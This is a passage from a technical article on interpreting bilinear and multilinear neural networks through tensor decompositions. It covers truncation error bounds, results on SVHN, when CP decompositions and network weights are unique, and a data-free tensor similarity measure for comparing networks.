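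The error is also at most √15, or about 3.9, times that of the best approximation with the same ranks. This is because there are 15 truncations, and the part each one removes is no larger than the best approximation's error. *An Efficient Randomized Hierarchical Tucker Decomposition* gives a similar factor of √(2d − 3) for an ordinary tensor of order d. *Linear Systems and Eigenvalue Problems* (2026), a list of open questions from a workshop, reports no known polynomial-time method that improves on such bounds in general for any tree format.

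### The cost

The number of operations is proportional to L·h⁴, because orthogonalising an h × h² matrix takes about h⁴ operations, and so does each step of the Gram recursion. For h = 256, that is about 4 billion operations per layer, which takes an ordinary computer little time. For h = 4,096, a common width for language models with several billion parameters, it is about 3 × 10¹⁴. Dooms and colleagues expect memory to run out first, since each layer tensor has h³ entries. At this width, one tensor would fill about 275 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers.

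Bilinear layers have a shortcut. Let K be the matrix of inner products between the tensors that the hidden units of one layer stand for. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, compute the corresponding matrix for the next layer directly from A and B. Up to a constant factor that they leave out, it is

½[(AKAᵀ) ⊙ (BKBᵀ) + (AKBᵀ) ⊙ (BKAᵀ)].

This takes about h³ steps and never forms the layer tensor. They use the recursion to compare two networks, but for a single network it gives the same information as orthogonalisation, because K = RRᵀ. A similar formula gives the Gram matrices from the output downwards. Finding the singular values of a wide network therefore takes fewer steps than the original count suggests.

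### House numbers in one to four layers

Dooms and colleagues tested χ-nets on SVHN, a set of photographs of digits from house numbers, which they converted to greyscale. They trained on the standard training images and a larger extra set, with added noise, and used a width of 256. The test accuracies were:

| Bilinear or hidden layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ-net | 83.8% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
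| ReLU network | 85.7% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.0% |

A linear model reached only 23%. χ-nets were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than the baseline at every depth, although the abstract describes their accuracy as equal. The one-layer ReLU network did slightly better than the three-layer χ-net. Dooms and colleagues also observed that ReLU networks gained from longer training while χ-nets sometimes did not, and the CompInterp tutorial reports a similar disadvantage when data are scarce.

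Most of the improvement over the linear model comes from the first bilinear layer, probably because some house numbers are light on dark and others dark on light, and squaring a match gives the same result for both. Three further layers add only 2.7 points, so SVHN is an easy test for a method meant to interpret deep networks. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues later reached 83% to 85% with one bilinear layer, half the width and about 73,000 training images.

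When Dooms and colleagues applied their algorithm to the three-layer model, removing about 70% of the dimensions at its internal indices left the accuracy unchanged, and removing about 90% lowered it slightly. The loss, which also depends on how confident the predictions are, dipped at around 90% before rising sharply. They tentatively suggest that the directions removed last form a core that generalises, while the others hold accidental correlations that partly balance one another.

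They also calculated an effective dimension for each internal index, which counts directions according to the size of their singular values:

| Internal index | SVD of each layer | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| After layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

Part of this contrast follows from the architecture. With ten classes, at most ten directions after layer 3 can affect the scores. The other 246, about 24% of all the dimensions at the four indices, are redundant whatever the network has learned, and an SVD of the output matrix would also have found them. The values after the first two layers are better evidence, because the architecture sets no such limit there.

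The constant explains some of the lowest values. It occupies a single direction with a large singular value. When Dooms and colleagues leave it out, the effective dimension is about 14 at every index, which they think reflects the complexity of the dataset.

### Nearly linear layers and visible digits

In the diagonalised model, interactions with the constant, which give the linear and constant terms, made up about 90% of the norm of the first two layers. These layers therefore mostly add up patterns from the embedding, and most of the multiplication happens in the third layer. The patterns looked like edges in particular places or like rough digits.

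Because of this near-linearity, features of the third layer can be displayed as images. Dooms and colleagues computed the eigenvectors of each class's interaction matrix in that layer, as for a single-layer model, and traced them back through the linear parts of the earlier layers to the pixels. The top eigenvector of each digit showed a typical example of the digit, and the second usually showed its most distinctive stroke. The negative eigenvectors tended to show strokes that would turn the digit into another one. For example, one for 5 showed a stroke that closes the top part and makes the digit look like a 9.

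They used these features to explain the classification of an ambiguous 3. The largest single contribution came from a feature that raised the score for 9. Many small negative contributions lowered that score, leaving it slightly below the score for 3. Someone who looked only at the strongest feature would have predicted the wrong class.

The pictures are approximate, unlike the tensor, because tracing features linearly leaves out every product that the first two layers compute. Those products could matter for a close decision even if they account for little of the norm. One could keep only the linear parts of these layers and measure the accuracy again to test the near-linearity directly.

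The figure of 90% also depends on the units of the input. Suppose a score is ax + bx², where x is the brightness of a pixel. If brightness is measured in units ten times as large, so that x = 10z, the same score is 10az + 100bz². The linear coefficient has grown by a factor of 10 and the quadratic one by a factor of 100. Rescaling the pixels and adjusting the embedding to match would therefore change the share of the norm that involves the constant, while leaving every prediction the same.

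### Small in norm, large in effect

The error bound applies to the norm of the tensor, and the effect on scores may be very different. In the two-input network above, dropping q changes the tensor by only 1%, and the score becomes 2x₁²x₂². But when only one pixel is nonzero, the entire score comes from the part that was dropped. At the input (1, 0), for example, the true score is 0.005 and the truncated score is 0.

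The background section's bound on the error in a score is too loose to be much help here, because it grows with ‖x‖⁸, which is over 4 billion for an image with 1,024 pixels of brightness ½ plus the constant. The evidence that truncation preserves the SVHN model's predictions is therefore its measured accuracy. Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss to future work. Their results also show that preserving the norm does not guarantee preserving accuracy. Removing 90% of the dimensions leaves about 26 per index on average, more than the effective dimensions of 2 to 13, but accuracy has already started to fall.

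The norm weights all entries of the tensor equally, including products of pixels that never occur together in photographs. This keeps the method independent of the data, so it can retain directions that matter only on unusual inputs. But it may also rank highly a direction that no realistic image activates. *Learning with tree-based tensor formats* (Grelier, Nouy and Chevreuil, 2018) avoids this problem by choosing features that make the tensor's squared norm equal the average squared output. Dooms and colleagues follow that paper's proof for their bound. However, its choice of features requires each mode to carry a separate, independent variable, while all the modes of a χ-net carry copies of the same input.

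Copying changes the average even for simple random inputs. If the entries of x are independent standard Gaussians, the average of (xᵀQx)² is 2‖Q‖² + (tr Q)², a special case of a formula that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues derive. With 256 inputs and ‖Q‖ = 1, a multiple of the identity matrix gives an average of 258, while a matrix with trace zero gives 2, even though the norm used for truncation is the same for both. For real images and three layers, the average squared score depends on the averages of products of 16 input entries, which would be hard to estimate in full. Dooms and colleagues say they are still working on using the dataset in the decomposition.

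Another difficulty is that the function does not determine the singular values. One two-layer network can compute the score 2x₁²x₂² by squaring √2 x₁x₂, which needs one hidden direction between the layers. Another can compute x₁² and x₂² first and then take twice their product. The second network's Gram matrix has two equal eigenvalues, so both of its hidden directions look equally important. Making each layer symmetric doesn't help, because both networks already have symmetric layers. Averaging the tensor over all rearrangements of its four modes would give the same result for both, but, as Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out, this would require the full tensor and destroy the tree. The effective dimension therefore depends on how a network computes its scores, not only on the score function.

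### Work after the χ-net

By April 2025, the CompInterp (2025) project page had announced work on extending these methods to convolutional networks and transformers. Few tests on deeper networks have been published so far. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, including Dooms, use the Gram recursion mainly on image and arithmetic models with one bilinear layer, and on a language model with two attention layers and no MLPs.

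*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) generalises the argument against analysing each layer separately. It considers methods that replace every part of a network with a simpler part that behaves the same. These methods can't simplify a pattern that spans several layers, because each replacement has to preserve what its own layer computes, even if later layers ignore it, as with the variable q in the two-input network.

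They also warn that a shorter description need not be easier to understand. By their criterion, compression improves an explanation only if the saving in describing the parts outweighs the added difficulty of interpreting them. The saving can be measured in bits, but the difficulty depends on the person. In their worked example, a linear classifier of animals and their colours, cutting one unnecessary connection shortens the description from 1,824 to 1,744 bits and separates the two tasks. Truncating a χ-net always makes the network smaller but may not separate tasks, because a singular direction can combine several unrelated patterns. Gauderis and colleagues propose using tensor networks to automate the search for better decompositions, which they leave to future work.

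## When the parts found by a decomposition are unique

Two networks can compute the same score and still have different singular directions between their layers, as with the two ways of computing 2x₁²x₂². The directions may therefore reflect chance in training or a convention of the algorithm, and other directions would describe the same classifier equally well. How much the parts can vary without changing the classifier depends on the format of the decomposition. Under certain conditions, CP allows no such variation.

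### Why matrices need an extra condition

If a matrix is a product AB, it is also (AS)(S⁻¹B) for any invertible matrix S. The columns of AS are mixtures of the columns of A, so the factors can be chosen almost freely. In the four-patch network with product pooling, for example, replacing the two channels with their sum and difference left the class tensor unchanged because the cross terms cancelled. The singular value decomposition removes this freedom by requiring orthonormal factors on both sides, a condition that comes from the method rather than the matrix. The solution is then unique, apart from signs, if the singular values all differ.

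### What a third mode adds

A third-order tensor is a stack of matrices. A CP decomposition writes every matrix in the stack as a weighted sum of the same rank-one terms, and only the weights change from matrix to matrix. Mixing two terms can leave one matrix unchanged, but the cross terms no longer cancel in the next matrix, where the two terms have different weights.

The section on bilinear layers gave an example in which eigenvectors miss the true patterns. A class has the score ⟨a, x⟩² + ⟨b, x⟩² with a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), and the eigenvectors of its matrix lie along a + b and a − b. Now suppose a second class has the score 2⟨a, x⟩². The two interaction matrices are

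Q₁ = [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]] and Q₂ = [[2, 0], [0, 0]].

Let P be the matrix with columns a and b, and let D be the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0. Then Q₁ = PPᵀ and Q₂ = PDPᵀ, so Q₂Q₁⁻¹ = PDP⁻¹, and its eigenvectors are a and b. This matrix is [[2, −1.5], [0, 0]], and its eigenvectors lie along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The second class lets us recover both patterns even though they aren't orthogonal.

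The method fails if the second class has the score 2⟨a, x⟩² + 2⟨b, x⟩². Q₂Q₁⁻¹ is then twice the identity, so every vector is an eigenvector. If all classes weight two patterns in the same proportion, their scores contain no information for separating them.

Joseph Kruskal turned this idea into a general condition in the 1970s. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest k for which every set of k columns is linearly independent. It can be smaller than the ordinary rank. For example, a matrix with the columns (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) has rank 2 but Kruskal rank 1, because two of its columns are proportional. Suppose a tensor of order three is a sum of R rank-one terms, and the vectors of each mode form the columns of the matrices A, B and C. In the form given by *Coupled tensor models for probability mass function estimation* (2025), Kruskal's theorem says that if

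k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2,

then the tensor has CP rank R and no other decomposition into R terms. "No other" ignores two trivial changes: reordering the terms, and rescaling the vectors within a term so that the factors cancel.

In the two-class example, R = 2 and all three Kruskal ranks are 2, so the condition holds with 6 on both sides. If both classes weight the patterns in the same proportion, k_C drops to 1 and the condition fails.

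A decomposition can be unique even when it has more terms than dimensions. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) gives the limit as 1.5d − 1 terms for a d × d × d tensor with factors in general position, which is 14 terms for d = 10. *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) notes that Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary. According to Borsoi and colleagues, newer results guarantee uniqueness for almost all sums of up to 34 terms at this size. The 2009 paper also shows that uniqueness is impossible if any of the three Kruskal ranks is below 2.

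For n modes, the Kruskal ranks must add up to at least 2R + n − 1. *A homogeneous geometry of low-rank tensors* (2025) notes that, as a consequence, it is enough for the vectors in each mode to be linearly independent when there are three or more modes, which is easier to check.

In a shallow network with product pooling, 16 patches and 100 features, the Kruskal ranks add up to 1,600 for almost all weights once there are at least 100 channels. The channels of a single class are therefore unique if there are at most 792 of them. In a deep network, the last pooling step joins two halves of the image, and the classes form a third mode. The scores determine the channels at that step if the left-hand tensors are linearly independent, the right-hand tensors are linearly independent, and no two channels have proportional output weights across the classes.

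These results are about scores, and predictions may determine less about the patterns. In the two-class example, the prediction depends only on ⟨b, x⟩² − ⟨a, x⟩². With u = (1, 3)/√10 and v = (3, −1)/√10, the same function is 0.8⟨u, x⟩² − 0.8⟨v, x⟩², so the predictions alone don't determine whether the classifier compares a with b or u with v. With three or more classes, there are at least two independent score differences, and the patterns can become unique again.

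### Rotating a shared index

Tucker, hierarchical Tucker and tensor-train decompositions are not unique in this sense. Two small tensors that share an index are multiplied along it like matrices, so one can insert SS⁻¹ between them, where S is an invertible matrix, and absorb S into the first tensor and S⁻¹ into the second. In the tensor-train classifier for digits, this changes the matrices of two neighbouring pixels but leaves every score the same.

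In the middle of the chain, each pixel has two m × m matrices, with 2m² entries in total, and each link allows an arbitrary S with m² entries, or 14,400 for m = 120. About half of the trained numbers therefore describe a choice of coordinates. A single hidden feature in such a chain has no special status unless some further condition selects it.

The function determines the space spanned by the features at a cut. If the features must also be orthonormal and sorted by singular value, and the singular values are all different, then the features themselves are unique up to sign, as with a matrix.

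Eigenvectors have the same exception. If two eigenvalues are equal, any pair of perpendicular vectors in the plane of their eigenvectors works equally well. If they are nearly equal, a small change to the matrix can turn the eigenvectors a lot. For example, the matrix [[1.01, 0], [0, 0.99]] has eigenvectors along the axes. Changing its off-diagonal entries from 0 to 0.01 turns them by 22.5 degrees, although no score changes by more than 0.01‖x‖². The two main eigenvalues of the language model's negation feature have opposite signs, so this problem doesn't arise between them.

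In a stack of bilinear layers, the truncation algorithm uses the eigenvectors of Gram matrices. The eigenvalues of these matrices are never negative, so directions of similar importance always have nearly equal eigenvalues. It is safer to keep or discard such directions as a group, because keeping only some of them keeps an arbitrary mixture of the group.

### When the scores determine a deep network's weights

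In *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) ask whether the score function alone determines the weights of a deep network. In their networks, each hidden unit in layer ℓ computes a weighted sum of its inputs and raises it to the power r_ℓ, called the activation degree.

Reordering the units of a hidden layer doesn't change a network's scores. Neither does multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by α and its outgoing weights by α^(−r), because (αt)^r = α^r t^r. Usevich and colleagues treat networks related in these ways as equivalent. An architecture is globally identifiable if, for all weights outside a set of measure zero, every network of that architecture with the same scores is equivalent to the original. It is finitely identifiable if the networks with the same scores fall into finitely many equivalence classes.

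For one hidden layer, the question is the same as for CP. With weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the scores are W₂(W₁x)^r, with the power taken entry by entry. Their tensor has one mode for the outputs and r modes for copies of the input, and each hidden unit contributes one rank-one term. Let the network have d₀ inputs, d₁ hidden units and d₂ outputs. For almost all weights, Kruskal's condition then becomes

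r ≥ [2d₁ − min(d₁, d₂)] / [min(d₀, d₁) − 1].

With three inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, the right side is 2, so squaring is enough. With only one output, the right side is 3, and squaring does fail, because a single quadratic score has just one matrix and its factors can be mixed without changing the matrix.

The main theorem reduces the identifiability of a deep network to that of such two-layer blocks. Each hidden layer forms a block with the next layer, and the theorem sets the block's number of inputs to the smallest width of any layer before the block, including the input. If all these blocks are finitely identifiable, so is the whole network.

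The proof works by counting dimensions. Each hidden unit can be rescaled in one way without changing the scores, so the number of independent directions in weight space that change the function is at most the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. The architecture is finitely identifiable exactly when almost all weights reach this maximum, and finding one choice of weights that reaches it is enough to prove that almost all do. Usevich and colleagues choose early layers that pass on powers of m inputs, x₁^R, …, x_m^R, where m is the smallest width so far. Treating these powers as new variables turns the last two layers into an ordinary two-layer network with m inputs, so one narrow layer makes the requirement stricter for every later layer.

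The conditions differ in strength:

| Condition | Status |
|---|---|
| Every two-layer block is finitely identifiable with its actual number of inputs | necessary, not sufficient |
| Every block is finitely identifiable with the reduced number of inputs | sufficient |
| The Kruskal bound on r, for one hidden layer | sufficient, not necessary |
| Widths of at least 2 that never increase, and degrees of at least 2 (at least 3 in the last hidden layer if there is one output) | sufficient, not necessary |
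| r_ℓ ≥ 2d_ℓ − 1 in every hidden layer, with all widths before the output at least 2 | sufficient, not necessary |
| With squares, no hidden layer wider than d(d + 1)/2, where d is the width before it | necessary |
| No two units in a layer with proportional incoming weights, and no unit with only zero outgoing weights | necessary for a given network |

For a layer of 256 units, the bound 2d − 1 requires a degree of 511, while the condition on non-increasing widths allows squared activations. The Kruskal bounds are also loose after a bottleneck. If the narrowest layer has 10 units and all activations are squares, these bounds allow up to 18 units in each later hidden layer, whereas stronger uniqueness results allow 45.

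The submitted version of the paper made the stronger claim that a deep network is identifiable if and only if all its two-layer blocks are, each with its actual number of inputs. This is false, and the published version gives a counterexample, a network with widths 2, 3, 3 and 1 that cubes its hidden units. Both blocks satisfy the Kruskal bound. The network has 18 weights and 6 scalings, so identifiability would require a 12-dimensional set of functions. But its score is a homogeneous polynomial of degree 9 in two variables, which has only 10 coefficients. Infinitely many inequivalent networks therefore give the same score.

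In another example, a network with particular weights computes the two scores (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)² by squaring x₁ and x₂, then squaring the sum and the difference of the results. A second network computes the same scores starting from x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. It uses their squares to form x₁² + x₂² and 2x₁x₂, then squares both. The first of these squares is the first score, and subtracting the second square from it gives the second score. Although each two-layer block in both networks is unique on its own, the whole network is not, so the first layer detects x₁ and x₂ in one network and their sum and difference in the other.

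The theorem rules out infinite ambiguity for almost all networks of this shape, but not a finite number of alternatives like these. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that its conditions also guarantee global identifiability. In *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties*, Massarenti and Mella (2025) claim to prove global identifiability for networks with several outputs under certain bounds on the degrees.

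Other proofs for plain networks require activations of very high degree. Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn (2026), in *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable*, cite a bound for pure powers that requires a degree above 2,053 at width 10, and a bound of 914 for general polynomial activations. Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks*, settle the general-polynomial case for networks with one hidden layer and for deep networks whose activation degrees increase from layer to layer.

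Skip connections make the problem much easier. Dahlgren and colleagues study networks of constant width in which each layer adds its output to its input. With squaring activations and no biases, almost all such networks are unique except for the sign of each unit's incoming weights, at any width and depth. The units can't be freely reordered or rescaled because unit i adds its output to coordinate i of the layer's input. Reordering is possible again if another linear map comes between the units and the addition, as in the tree network DTTN-S.

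None of these theorems directly covers bilinear layers. A bilinear unit computes ⟨w, x⟩⟨w′, x⟩ = ¼⟨w + w′, x⟩² − ¼⟨w − w′, x⟩². In the terms used by Usevich and colleagues, it is a pair of squaring units whose outgoing weights are negatives of each other. Such weights form a set of measure zero, so a theorem that holds for almost all weights may fail for them.

### Computing the parts

Unique parts may still be hard to find. Computing the CP rank is NP-hard, and *Most tensor problems are NP-hard* (2009) proves the same for many other natural problems on tensors of order three. These results concern the worst case, however. When the factors in two modes are linearly independent, the eigenvector calculation above finds them quickly, and Usevich and colleagues note that efficient algorithms can also recover the weights under their Kruskal bound. A trained network with one hidden layer may not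 require a search at all, because its weights already form a CP decomposition. If those weights satisfy Kruskal's condition, the hidden units are the unique parts.

Approximation causes a different problem. A matrix always has a best approximation of a given rank, but a tensor may not. Consider the score 3x₁²x₂ and networks with two cubing units. For any n,

n(x₁ + x₂/n)³ − nx₁³ = 3x₁²x₂ + 3x₁x₂²/n + x₂³/n².

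The error goes to zero as n grows, but no two cubing units give the score exactly, so no pair is best. For n = 100 and the input (1, 1), the two units contribute about 103.03 and −100. These nearly cancel, leaving about 3.03, while the true score is 3. A picture of either unit would show little more than x₁.

*Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem* proves that the set of tensors with no best low-rank approximation has positive volume, so a random tensor can be one of them. Tucker, hierarchical Tucker and tensor-train approximations don't have this problem. *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) shows that if a tensor satisfies Kruskal's condition, sums with fewer terms than its own decomposition can't get arbitrarily close to it. Such a tensor may still have no best approximation with fewer terms.

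Noise can also make unique parts unreliable. Suppose the second class in the example with patterns a and b has the score ⟨a, x⟩² + 1.01⟨b, x⟩². The decomposition is unique because the two classes weight the patterns in slightly different proportions. Adding 0.01(ccᵀ − bbᵀ) to the second matrix, where c is any other vector of length 1, changes no score by more than 0.01‖x‖². Yet the new decomposition, which is also unique, contains c instead of b, so it is useless as evidence for b. *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) mentions versions of Kruskal's theorem that tolerate noise, but they can't help in a case like this. One should perturb the tensor slightly and decompose it again before relying on its parts.

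### Does a unique part mean anything?

*On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of third-order tensors* (2013) suggests that a unique CP decomposition may reveal interpretable components of the data. Usevich and colleagues also call identifiability critical for interpretability. Uniqueness is a reasonable minimum requirement for claims about a function. The scores alone don't support the claim that a classifier works by detecting a certain stroke if an equally short decomposition of the same scores contains no such stroke.

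Uniqueness is weak evidence that a part is meaningful. The theorems hold for almost all weights, so they apply to nearly every network with random weights before training. The hidden units of such a network can be unique and still correspond to nothing in the data. An overfitted network that relies on stray pixels at the border of the image can also have unique parts.

A part is also unique only under the rules of a particular decomposition. In the two-class example, the eigenvectors of Q₁ are unique because its eigenvalues differ, while a and b are unique because they must describe both classes. Both descriptions of the first class are exact, but they show different patterns. Kruskal's theorem doesn't determine whether a person should prefer orthogonal patterns or shared ones.

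Parts that are not unique can still support correct predictions. If two eigenvectors have equal eigenvalues, each one is arbitrary, but the choice of pair doesn't change how removing both affects any score. The features of the bilinear autoencoders mentioned earlier are an example, because only their subspaces were consistent between training runs.

An explanation may also concern one particular network rather than the function it computes. In the network that starts by squaring x₁ and x₂, replacing the hidden value x₁² with zero turns both scores into x₂⁴. This is true even though another network computes the same original scores without forming x₁² on its own. Someone who wants to edit a trained network needs facts of this kind. Non-uniqueness doesn't make them false, but it means they may not hold for another network with identical scores.

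## Comparing two networks by the inner product of their weight tensors

Two networks with different weights may still compute the same function, so comparing their weights directly can be misleading. Comparing their outputs avoids this problem but covers only the inputs tested. In May 2026, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues proposed comparing the weight tensors instead. The weight tensor of a multilinear model determines its scores on every input, and the inner product of two such tensors can be computed without any data and without constructing either tensor. This measure, called tensor similarity, could help determine whether fine-tuning has changed a model or whether a simplified network still behaves like the original.

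### What outputs and raw weights miss

Two networks can give the same outputs on every test image and still disagree on other images. For example, adding a multiple of x₁² − x₂² to the two-pixel classifier's score doesn't change the score on the four images with pixels of ±1, but can change it on others.

Raw weights have the opposite problem, because different weights can compute the same function. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) groups all the weight settings that compute one function into a functional equivalence class. Two simple ways to move within a class are reordering and rescaling hidden units, both of which *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists for ReLU networks.

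A small example shows how unreliable a cosine between raw weights can be. One bilinear network computes x₁² + x₂² by squaring each input. Another uses the identity

x₁² + x₂² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)²

and squares (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. All output weights are 1. If we put all the weights of each network into one long vector, the cosine between the two vectors is only ⅓. Now divide all the incoming weights in both networks by 10 and multiply the output weights by 100. Neither function changes, but the cosine rises to almost exactly 1, because the output weights now dominate both vectors.

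The usual remedy is to match the hidden units before comparing. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) does this with an approximate matching algorithm and notes that the resulting cosine is only a lower bound on the highest cosine any matching could give. In the original example, reordering the units and reversing their signs raises the cosine from ⅓ to at most about 0.80, so even perfect matching doesn't show that the two networks compute the same function.

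ReLU networks have the same difficulty. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) gives two networks, each with one input and two hidden units. The first computes max(x, 0) + max(2x, 0) and the second computes 1.5 max(x, 0) + 0.75 max(2x, 0), so both compute 3 max(x, 0). Multiplying each unit's incoming weight by its outgoing weight gives 1 and 2 in the first network, and 1.5 and 1.5 in the second. Rescaling a unit leaves this product unchanged, so no combination of reordering and rescaling turns one network into the other.

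### A cosine between functions

Let S and T be the weight tensors of two multilinear models with the same inputs and outputs. Their tensor similarity is

sim(S, T) = ⟨S, T⟩ / (‖S‖ ‖T‖),

after a step that makes both tensors symmetric in their input modes. It lies between −1 and 1. For a single bilinear layer, ⟨S, T⟩ is the sum over classes of tr(Q_c R_c), where Q_c and R_c are the two networks' interaction matrices for class c. The hidden units no longer appear in these matrices, so reordering, rescaling or mixing them has no effect as long as the scores stay the same. In the example with squares, both networks have the identity as their interaction matrix, and their similarity is 1.

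Symmetrisation is necessary because the copies of the input are interchangeable. Take the polynomial x₁²x₂ and tensors of order three. A tensor with a single 1 at position (1, 1, 2) gives this polynomial, and so does one with a single 1 at (2, 1, 1). Their inner product is 0, although they describe the same function. Averaging each tensor over all rearrangements of its modes puts ⅓ at (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1) in both cases, and the similarity becomes 1. With n copies of the input the average is

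S_sym(c, i₁, …, iₙ) = (1/n!) Σ S(c, i_σ(1), …, i_σ(n)),

where the sum runs over all n! permutations σ. The class mode c stays in place, because exchanging two classes does change the classifier. Averaging a second time changes nothing, so the operation is a projection, and the part it removes contributes nothing to any score.

What remains corresponds one-to-one to the function. Mathematicians call this fact polarisation: every polynomial whose terms all have degree n comes from exactly one symmetric tensor of order n. For n = 2, one can read the entries of Q off the scores p(x) = xᵀQx with

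Q(i, j) = ½[p(e_i + e_j) − p(e_i) − p(e_j)],

where e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. For general n, the entry at (i₁, …, iₙ) is the nth derivative of p with respect to those n variables, divided by n!. For x₁²x₂, the derivative with respect to x₁, x₁ and x₂ is 2, which gives 2/6 = ⅓ as before. Appending a constant 1 to the input extends the correspondence to polynomials with terms of any degree up to n.

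The guarantee then follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ⟨S, T⟩ ≤ ‖S‖ ‖T‖, where equality holds for nonzero tensors only if S = kT for some k > 0. For symmetric tensors, a similarity of 1 therefore means that one network's scores equal the other's multiplied by a positive constant, which is the same for every input and class. The two networks then predict the same classes, although their softmax probabilities may differ.

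Two weight tensors can differ noticeably even when their similarity is only slightly below 1. If both tensors have norm 1, the norm of their difference is √(2 − 2 sim), so a similarity of 0.99 still leaves a difference of about 14%. That difference could lie in a few products that determine certain predictions.

Conversely, two classifiers can make identical predictions and have a low similarity, because adding the same tensor to every class changes the similarity but not the predictions. For example, one network might give its two classes the scores s and −s, while another gives them s + t and −s + t. If the tensors of s and t have equal norms, the similarity is only 0.71, and it falls towards 0 as t grows. Subtracting each network's average class tensor from all of its class tensors before comparing would remove this effect.

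### One layer at a time

For a stack of layers, the full tensor is too large to build, but the inner product is still easy to compute. The method is the same recursion that gives the Gram matrices of a single network, applied to two networks at once. Let G(p, q) be the inner product between the tensor of hidden unit p in the first network and that of hidden unit q in the second. At the input, G is the identity matrix. If a layer of the first network computes D(Lx ⊙ Rx) and the corresponding layer of the second has the matrices D′, L′ and R′, the next matrix is

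½ D [(L G L′ᵀ) ⊙ (R G R′ᵀ) + (L G R′ᵀ) ⊙ (R G L′ᵀ)] D′ᵀ.

The two terms in the bracket come from symmetrising the layer. The first pairs L with L′ and R with R′, and the second pairs L with R′ and R with L′. Symmetrising one network is enough, because a symmetric tensor has inner product 0 with the part that symmetrisation would remove from the other. After the last layer, G has one row and one column per class, and its diagonal sums to ⟨S, T⟩. Running the recursion for each network with itself gives the norms. The two networks may have different hidden widths.

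For the two networks that compute x₁² + x₂², all four products in the bracket equal the matrix [[1, 1], [1, −1]]/√2. The entrywise product of this matrix with itself is ½ everywhere, so the bracket is a matrix of ones. Its entries sum to 4, and half of that is 2. Each weight tensor also has squared norm 2, so the similarity is 2/2 = 1.

Dividing the diagonal entry G(c, c) by the norms of the two class tensors also measures how similarly the networks score class c alone.

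This recursion symmetrises each layer separately, which weakens the guarantee for stacks. In an extreme case, the two-layer networks described earlier both compute 2x₁²x₂², but their similarity is 0. One squares √2 x₁x₂, so its tensor is nonzero only where the first two indices differ and the last two differ. The other multiplies x₁² by x₂², so its tensor is nonzero only where the first two indices are equal. The tensors therefore have no nonzero entry in common.

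Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026) write in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* that a similarity of 1 characterises functional equivalence under the assumptions stated by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues. With layer-by-layer symmetrisation, a similarity of 1 still proves that two stacks compute the same scores up to a positive factor, but a low similarity does not prove that they differ. This limitation probably matters less for nearby checkpoints of one training run, which tend to compute their scores in similar ways, than for deep networks trained independently.

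### Averaging over Gaussian inputs

A second version of the measure compares the two networks' outputs on random inputs whose entries are independent standard Gaussians. It multiplies the networks' scores for each class, sums the products over classes, and averages this sum over the inputs. Normalizing the result by the corresponding averages for each network with itself gives the cosine between their outputs. For multilinear models, one can compute this cosine exactly from the weights.

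Take two quadratic scores with symmetric matrices A and B. Their product contains terms of the form x_i x_j x_k x_l. The average of such a term is the number of ways to split the four factors into two pairs with equal indices. Pairing i with j and k with l gives tr(A)tr(B), and each of the two other pairings gives tr(AB). Hence

average of (xᵀAx)(xᵀBx) = 2 tr(AB) + tr(A) tr(B).

The plain inner product is tr(AB) alone. If A is the 2 × 2 identity matrix and B = diag(1, 0), the scores are x₁² + x₂² and x₁², and their plain similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71. With the Gaussian average, the numerator is 2 + 2 = 4 and the norms are √8 and √3, so the similarity is 4/√24, or about 0.82.

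The Gaussian value is higher because both scores are positive on average. Subtracting each score's mean removes exactly the term tr(A)tr(B), so the plain similarity of two quadratic scores is their correlation over Gaussian inputs. The difference can be large with more inputs. If one score is the sum of the squares of 100 pixels and the other is the sum of the squares of 100 different pixels, the plain similarity is 0 because the scores share no pixels. The Gaussian similarity is 10,000/10,200, or about 0.98, because both sums are usually close to 100. Which value is more useful depends on whether a shared average should count as a similarity.

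For symmetric tensors of order n, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues derive the sum

Σ_m c(n, m) ⟨τᵐS, τᵐT⟩,

where τ sets two input indices equal and sums over them, as a trace does, and m runs from 0 to n/2, rounded down. The weight c(n, m) counts the pairings with m pairs inside each tensor. For n = 2, the weights are 2 and 1, as above. For n = 4, they are 24, 72 and 9, so the traces can easily outweigh the plain inner product. The formula leaves out the appended constant, which is not random.

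They describe the Gaussian version as a stricter test of equivalence. For fully symmetric tensors, though, both versions equal 1 in the same cases, because a nonzero polynomial has a positive average square over Gaussian inputs. The versions differ only in their values below 1. For stacks, the Gaussian version has an advantage: it depends only on the outputs, so it gives 1 for the two networks that compute 2x₁²x₂². But the formula requires full symmetry, which the layer-by-layer recursion does not provide.

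### Adding and removing a digit

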